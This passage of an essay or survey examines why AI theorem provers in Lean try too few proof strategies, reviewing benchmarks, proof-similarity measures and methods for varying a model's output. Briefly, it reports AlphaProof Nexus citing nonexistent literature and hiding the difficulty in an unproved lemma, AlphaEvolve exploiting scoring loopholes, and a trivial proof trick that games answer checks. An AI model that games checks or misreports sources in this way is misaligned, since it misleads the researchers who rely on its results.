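Burton concludes that reinforcement learning caused the collapse. The base model proved nothing with or without skeletons, and Goedel-Prover, trained only on examples, solved ten fewer theorems with them on average. But DeepSeek had also trained its model on example proofs before using reinforcement learning, so a comparison with the base model can't separate the effects of the two stages. A newer DeepSeek prover, also trained with reinforcement learning, solved only one more theorem with skeletons than without (127 versus 126), although no model had solved three of those 127 under ordinary sampling. Burton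 accepts that skeletons may just help weak provers more.

The study therefore supports only the conclusion that one small prover missed proofs within its ability because it kept starting in the same few ways. It provides little evidence about current systems, which receive error messages and can change their approach. MiniF2F is also no longer a hard test for the best of them.

### Proofs that differ from the human ones

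The company Axiom reports in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that its system, AxiomProver, solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam competition in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. Axiom compared these proofs with human solutions and classed some problems as ones where people and AxiomProver had taken completely different approaches. Problem B1 involves the centre of a circle through three points, and Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, quotes Axiom's conclusion that a prover doesn't need a separate geometry program. Axiom was judging its own system, but it published the proofs, so others can check the comparison.

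A better case comes from optimization, where researchers studied an algorithm for problems that involve minimizing a quantity over one set of variables while maximizing it over another. Earlier researchers had analysed the algorithm with differential equations, treating its steps as continuous motion. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus instead worked directly with the relation between one step and the next. It proved that the error shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps, which improved on the earlier bound. The researchers had let the system choose the algorithm's settings as well as the proof, and the better bound depended on a choice nobody had used before. Other researchers have since extended the result. The proof clearly departs from the earlier human approach, although relations between successive steps are a standard tool in optimization.

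Most of the nine Erdős solutions are harder to classify because no human proof existed to compare them with. They used familiar techniques, such as building a set in widely separated blocks and using the Chinese remainder theorem to control which numbers divide which, but combining these techniques could still have required a new idea.

Lean itself can't measure how much two proofs differ, because it treats all proofs of a statement as equal. Nikolaou tried 18 automatic measures on 19 Lean proofs of three theorems. One of the best compared all the library results that two proofs depend on, directly or indirectly. Pairs of proofs that Nikolaou considered the same had an average similarity of 1.00, compared with 0.66 for related proofs and 0.45 for very different ones. These categories were one person's judgement, and the measure gave at least one odd result. For the theorem that there are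 infinitely many primes, it rated Goldbach's proof as more similar to Euclid's than a proof that simply cites Mathlib's version of Euclid's argument, even though Goldbach's uses a different construction.

Two proofs can also use different concepts but produce the same result when run as programs. In 1955 Hillel Furstenberg used topology, the study of open and closed sets, to prove that there are infinitely many primes. His written proof looks nothing like Euclid's. Nikolaou wrote both in a small proof system that can run a proof as a program, then gave each one finite lists of primes. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, Euclid's method multiplies the primes and adds 1 to get 30,031, whose smallest prime factor is 59. Furstenberg's proof also produces 59. Someone comparing the calculations might therefore count one idea here, although someone comparing the concepts would count two.

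### What a formal proof leaves out

A prover can work only on a formal statement, which may mistranslate the original problem. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on the Formal Conjectures collection, it "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture because the Lean version lacked a necessary condition. For questions that ask for an answer, *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) also notes that Lean checks the proof but not whether the system worked out the answer. If a question asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, a system could submit the unevaluated sum and prove that it equals itself. Lean would accept this, although the answer people want is 10,000.

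The library also affects which problems a prover can solve. AlphaProof's developers left olympiad geometry to another program because Mathlib did not support it well. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their successes were concentrated in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where the library is well developed and problems often break into manageable parts. In a field with few formal definitions, a prover may have to build much of the background before it can use even a simple idea, so a low score there is weak evidence that it lacks ideas.

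Formal proofs can also be hard to learn from. AxiomProver's solution to one Putnam problem, A3, has 1,333 lines, 78 theorems and 1,701 tactics, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. Some of the length comes from facts a person would consider obvious, so length is a poor guide to how difficult the main idea was. People still write the explanations when these proofs become research papers. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals had accepted work based on AxiomProver's proofs by May 2026, each time with an article written by people.

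### Is the bottleneck variety or skill?

On many problems with known solutions, provers seem to fail more often by carrying out a strategy badly than by never trying the right one. *MathAdv* (2026) finds that many failed proofs start from a reasonable idea but go wrong because a step is missing, a tactic doesn't suit the goal or the model cites a lemma that doesn't exist. In h1, tools for searching the library and testing fragments raised the number of Putnam problems solved from 49 to 69 out of 100. These tools mostly help with single steps, though a search can occasionally suggest a strategy.

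Failures on open problems look different. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined AlphaProof Nexus's best unsuccessful attempts and found that it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that only reworded the original problem. It did this even when prompted not to. Other attempts relied on results that it wrongly claimed were in the literature. In the first kind of failure, at least, the system seems to have had no workable idea, so more skill with Lean would probably not have been enough.

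To separate the two causes, researchers could extend the test of naming a strategy in the prompt. They would choose theorems that a prover fails to prove in 64 attempts but that have human proofs more recent than its training data. The prover would then try again with the same budget under four conditions:

| Condition | Help with the strategy | Help with single steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
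| 2 | One sentence naming the main idea of the human proof | None |
| 3 | None | A stronger prover fills small gaps |
| 4 | The same sentence | The same stronger prover |

If the prover solved many more theorems when given the idea than when the gaps were filled, lack of variety would be the main problem. The opposite result would suggest weak execution. If only the fourth condition helped, the prover would need both kinds of help. The stronger prover should fill only gaps that an expert considers routine, since otherwise it might introduce its own strategy. Some prompts should also name a plausible but unhelpful idea, because Burton's irrelevant comments show that extra text alone can change the score.

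Researchers would also need to read a sample of the original failed attempts. If the prover had already tried the human strategy in 20 of its 64 attempts, naming that strategy could still help by making the prover use it more often, but the prover would not have overlooked it. Researchers should analyse contest and research problems separately, since existing evidence suggests that provers fail on them for different reasons.

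## Ways to make a model try different ideas

Naming the main idea in a prompt works only if somebody already knows it. Researchers have therefore tried to get different ideas out of a model without supplying them, by changing the prompt, the training, the search or the way the model plans. These methods can make a model's output more varied or help it solve more problems, but many of the experiments measure only variety.

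### Changing the prompt

The easiest method is to ask for several answers at once. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also ask the model to state a probability for each answer. In their main example, a model asked for a coffee joke in five separate requests tells the same joke every time, but it tells five different jokes when a single request asks for five with their probabilities. They argue that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five is a range of jokes.

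They trace part of the sameness to the people who judge answers during training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the raters tended to prefer the one that a base model found more probable. Suppose this adds α log a to the reward, where a is the base model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the preference. If training also has a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, the ideal probabilities of equally good answers are proportional to

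a^(1 + α/β)

If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes eight times as probable. This effect can't explain the narrowing when rewards come from Lean, because Lean accepts an unusual proof as readily as a typical one.

The method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *Verbalized Sampling* also tests it indirectly in mathematics. GPT-4.1 used the method to write 1,000 competition problems, and a small model trained on them scored 45.5% on three mathematics tests. The small model scored 42.1% when GPT-4.1 had listed the problems without probabilities, and 34.5% when GPT-4.1 had written them one at a time. More varied training problems therefore seem to help, but this doesn't show that the same prompt would produce more approaches to a single hard problem. Asking for probabilities may not add much either. In *No Single Best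 Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for up to 100 of them, and 87.2% when asked for probabilities as well. Asking for probabilities slightly helped a small Llama model.

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) have the model write a random string and use it to make a choice. To choose among three options, the model could write "k7Q", add the characters' standard computer codes (107 + 55 + 81 = 243) and divide by 3. The remainder is 0, so it would choose the first option. On a test of open-ended requests, the number of distinct answers among eight rose from 4.70 to 6.19. Misaki and Akiba warn that the method is not effective for tasks with one correct answer, such as mathematics problems. A theorem can have many proofs, though, so one could ask a model to list ten strategies and use the string to pick one. The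 model would then no longer start every attempt with the same strategy, but it still couldn't pick one missing from its list.

### Changing the training

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt by itself, so the tenth copy of a correct solution earns as much as the first. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reward groups of attempts instead. They multiply the share of correct attempts in a group by the number of different strategies, divided by the size of the group. For groups of four, this gives:

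| Group | Share correct | Strategies ÷ 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct attempts with one strategy | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three correct, three strategies in the group | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Two correct, four strategies in the group | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None correct, four strategies in the group | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each attempt gets credit according to the scores of the groups that contain it. A wrong attempt can therefore become more likely if it brings a new strategy to groups that also contain correct attempts. But if every attempt at a problem fails, every group scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem, just as in ordinary training.

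Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, give more weight to unusual solutions. A second model sorts the attempts by strategy, and the training program gives each attempt less weight the more others share its strategy. At full strength, if five correct attempts share one strategy and a sixth uses another, the sixth counts five times as much as each of the others. The same formula reduces the penalty for failed attempts that use a common strategy, but leaves the full penalty on those that use a rare one. This could discourage new ideas that haven't worked yet, which an open problem may need.

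Both methods have helped models solve more problems. Orney and colleagues report gains in pass@k of up to 20% on mathematics tests with a 4-billion-parameter model. With ordinary training, the model did worse than its base version with as few as 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues averaged pass@k over every number of attempts from 1 to 64 on AIME problems. Their model scored 16.0%, compared with 11.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 13.1% before either kind of training. But on a harder set of mathematics questions with up to 256 attempts, it only matched the untrained model.

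These tests check final answers, so a model that gives more varied answers could score higher by guessing. Guessing probably doesn't explain all of Orney and colleagues' gain, because their model did as well as or better than the others when scored on its most frequent answer. Hu and colleagues examined the solutions to 20 AIME problems. In 32 attempts at each problem, their model found more of the known human methods than the untrained model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five methods, while the untrained model found two. They did not include a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in this comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra weight contributed.

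*SetPO* (2026) also rewards sets of attempts. It raised average accuracy on single attempts at mathematics problems from 47.2% to 52.8% and improved pass@k. Before reinforcement learning begins, *PRISM* (2026) teaches a model to produce different kinds of answer on demand, which preserves variety during later training in mathematics and programming.

A model can also learn several styles and use the one the prompt specifies. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that trains one model to answer in six numbered roles. The prompt gives only the role's number, and training determines what each role does. An answer earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five roles' answers, but only if a scoring model rates it good enough compared with the original model's answers. Without this condition, the model could earn the bonus by writing nonsense.

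In 100 replies to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model named 40 different shades. The original model named 18, or 16 with String Seed of Thought, which works poorly on small models. MoDA also raised average accuracy on seven general tests by 10.3 percentage points. Those tests scored single attempts, so the gain doesn't show that variety between attempts helped solve any problems.

There is better evidence on that point for a related method. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, divide attempts evenly between strategies, using either separate models or one model with a label for each strategy. The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose that strategy A succeeds 20% of the time on half of a set of problems and never on the rest, that B does the reverse, and that the model can't tell which kind of problem it has. With ten attempts per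 problem, the average success rates are:

- 44.6% if the model always uses the same strategy, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.446.
- 65.1% if it picks a strategy at random for each attempt, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651.
- 67.2% if it makes exactly five attempts with each, since 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672.

Most of the gain comes from using more than one strategy, and very little from exactly how the attempts are split. Splitting also lowers the chance of success on the problems where A works, since ten attempts with A would solve those 89.3% of the time and splitting leaves A with fewer.

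Wu and colleagues tested this on number puzzles with two search strategies. The first follows one line of calculation to its end before trying another, while the second compares many first steps before going deeper. Models trained on both strategies often used mostly one on a given puzzle, even when the training data contained equal amounts of each. Training a separate model for each strategy raised pass@k by up to 8% with 1,024 attempts, and by up to 20% on puzzles that only one strategy could usually solve. For mathematics, the two strategies were the solution styles of two stronger models. A model trained with a separate label for each style did as well with 256 attempts as an ordinarily trained model did with 1,024.

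### Searching among partial solutions

Search methods choose which unfinished solutions to continue, without changing the model. The method in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* keeps 16 partial solutions, continues each in four ways and selects 16 of the 64 results. To choose them, it interrupts every solution and makes the model give a final answer immediately. It favours answers in which the model has high confidence and whose internal representations differ from those of answers already selected.

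On puzzles where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, this search raised the share of known kinds of solution found in 16 answers from 61.8% to 69.1%. Ordinary sampling found 67.8% with the same amount of computation, which was enough for 29 answers. The share of answers that were correct fell slightly with the search, from 95.6% to 94.5%.

This search gave the same answer, 6 × 4 + 2 − 2, all 16 times for the numbers 2, 2, 4 and 6. Giving variety more weight did not help. The same trick of adding and subtracting a repeated number appeared in other puzzles, such as 12 × 2 + 6 − 6. A search of this kind can't select an idea that none of its candidates contains. It would be harder to use on proofs, because they have no final answer to ask for halfway through. The model's confidence may also be misleading on unfamiliar problems.

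Evolutionary search can go further because it builds new attempts from earlier partial successes. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, a language model read a few of the best programs found so far and wrote a new one. Another program ran it, scored it and stored it in an archive. The archive was divided into several "islands" that developed separately, so that one early success couldn't take over the whole archive. From time to time, FunSearch emptied the worst half of the islands and restarted them with good programs from the others. For a version of the card game Set with eight features, FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards that contains no valid set. The previous record was 496. Hu and colleagues trace such archives to older work on evolution and note that they greatly improve exploration when successes are rare.

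FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, came out in May 2025. Applying Strassen's algorithm twice multiplies two 4 × 4 tables of numbers with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48. When its developers made every attempt start from the same initial program, results got worse on both kinds of problem they tried. Building on earlier attempts therefore helped, but the test didn't measure how much the archive's variety contributed. In November 2025 Terence Tao, Adam Wagner and two colleagues reported on 67 problems they had given to AlphaEvolve. It matched the best known result on most and improved on several, though it sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring.

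These are new mathematical results, but finding them depended on scores that reward partial progress. A layout of 511 cards scores almost as well as one of 512, while Lean rejects a proof with one gap just as it rejects nonsense. AlphaProof Nexus ranked partial proofs against one another in an attempt to measure such progress, but its basic version solved the same nine Erdős problems without the ranking.

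### Choosing an idea before writing

A mathematician usually needs some idea of the strategy before writing the first line of a proof. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* that learning to predict one token at a time is poor preparation for this. One of their examples is a riddle: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invents the riddle has to think of the punchline before writing the question. But when a model in training predicts "sneakers", the words "shoes" and "spies" are already in the text. This makes the prediction easy, so the model gets little practice in choosing the punchline first.

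The researchers tested the argument on small artificial tasks. In one, the model had to name two "children" and then the "parent" they shared. With 100 parents and 50 children each, a model that picks the parent first has to learn only 5,000 connections, while one that goes straight from one child to another has to learn about 250,000 pairs. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model partly to predict all the tokens of an answer at once, without seeing the earlier ones. On two tasks of this kind, the share of its outputs that were valid, new and different from each other rose nearly fivefold. Much smaller models of the same type gained little or nothing.

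Nagarajan and colleagues also put a random string in front of every training example, then gave the trained model new strings. Its outputs varied even at temperature 0. This may be because the string lets the model settle on one idea at the start instead of keeping many open at every token. The researchers say they don't understand why meaningless strings work so well.

Nagarajan and colleagues' argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and current theorem-proving systems commonly use both. A model that reasons first can write the punchline in its notes and then write the riddle. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that their parent-and-child task needs no advance planning if the parent comes first. This leaves open how a model picks the idea to write down first. They doubt that listing candidates one by one is practical when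 there are very many of them.

Later tests provide only indirect evidence. In *Moir* (2026), a single random token at the start of an otherwise empty prompt cut the share of outputs that began with the most common token from over 52% to 0.66%. That token was only a formatting marker, so the change may have had little to do with ideas. More relevantly, Orney and colleagues found that attempts at the same mathematics problem diverged earlier in the text after their training than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Choosing between strategies sooner would cause this, but so could different wording.

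### Where human mathematicians get their variety

Mathematicians have lasting differences in what they have studied and which approaches they find promising. One with an unusual idea may develop it for years, while a model's attempt may end after a few hours, and an independent new attempt starts without any memory of the idea.

Mathematics also rewards rare solutions. The first person to publish an argument gets most of the credit and the tenth gets almost none, so mathematicians have a reason to try ideas their colleagues have overlooked. They can also combine their partial ideas. In 2009 Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about patterns in high-dimensional grids. Over 37 days, 27 people posted about 800 substantial comments and found a proof together.

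A community can still overlook an approach for decades, as the unit distance problem shows.

Copies of one model have less variety to begin with, because they share the same training and favor the same approaches. Giving ten thousand copies the same prompt, with no communication between them, is the same as running one model ten thousand times. Copies work more like a community when they get different tasks and exchange results, as Claude's 60 subagents did. But if another copy assigns the tasks, the range of ideas still depends largely on which approaches that copy chooses.

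Training models differently seems to matter more than using more of them. As a check on their puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues split the training examples into two groups at random and trained a model on each group. This sometimes helped, but never more than splitting the examples by strategy.

Models from different companies are trained at least somewhat differently, so they can favour different solutions to the same problem, even though their answers to open-ended requests are often similar. In the February round of First Proof, OpenAI's system solved five of the ten problems and Google's solved six, and together they covered perhaps eight. Eight is also the expected total if one system's success on a problem were unrelated to the other's (10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 8). If Google's six had included all of OpenAI's five, the total would have been only six. Ten problems are too few to measure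 the overlap well, and OpenAI's staff gave its system some help, but the result suggests that trying a second company's model can help more than making further attempts with the first.

However, these companies train their models on much of the same published mathematics and reward them for much the same thing, a solution that passes a check. Their models may therefore all neglect an approach that seems unpromising from the literature. A specialist can sometimes suggest such an approach in a few words, as Alpöge may have done for the Riemann hypothesis.
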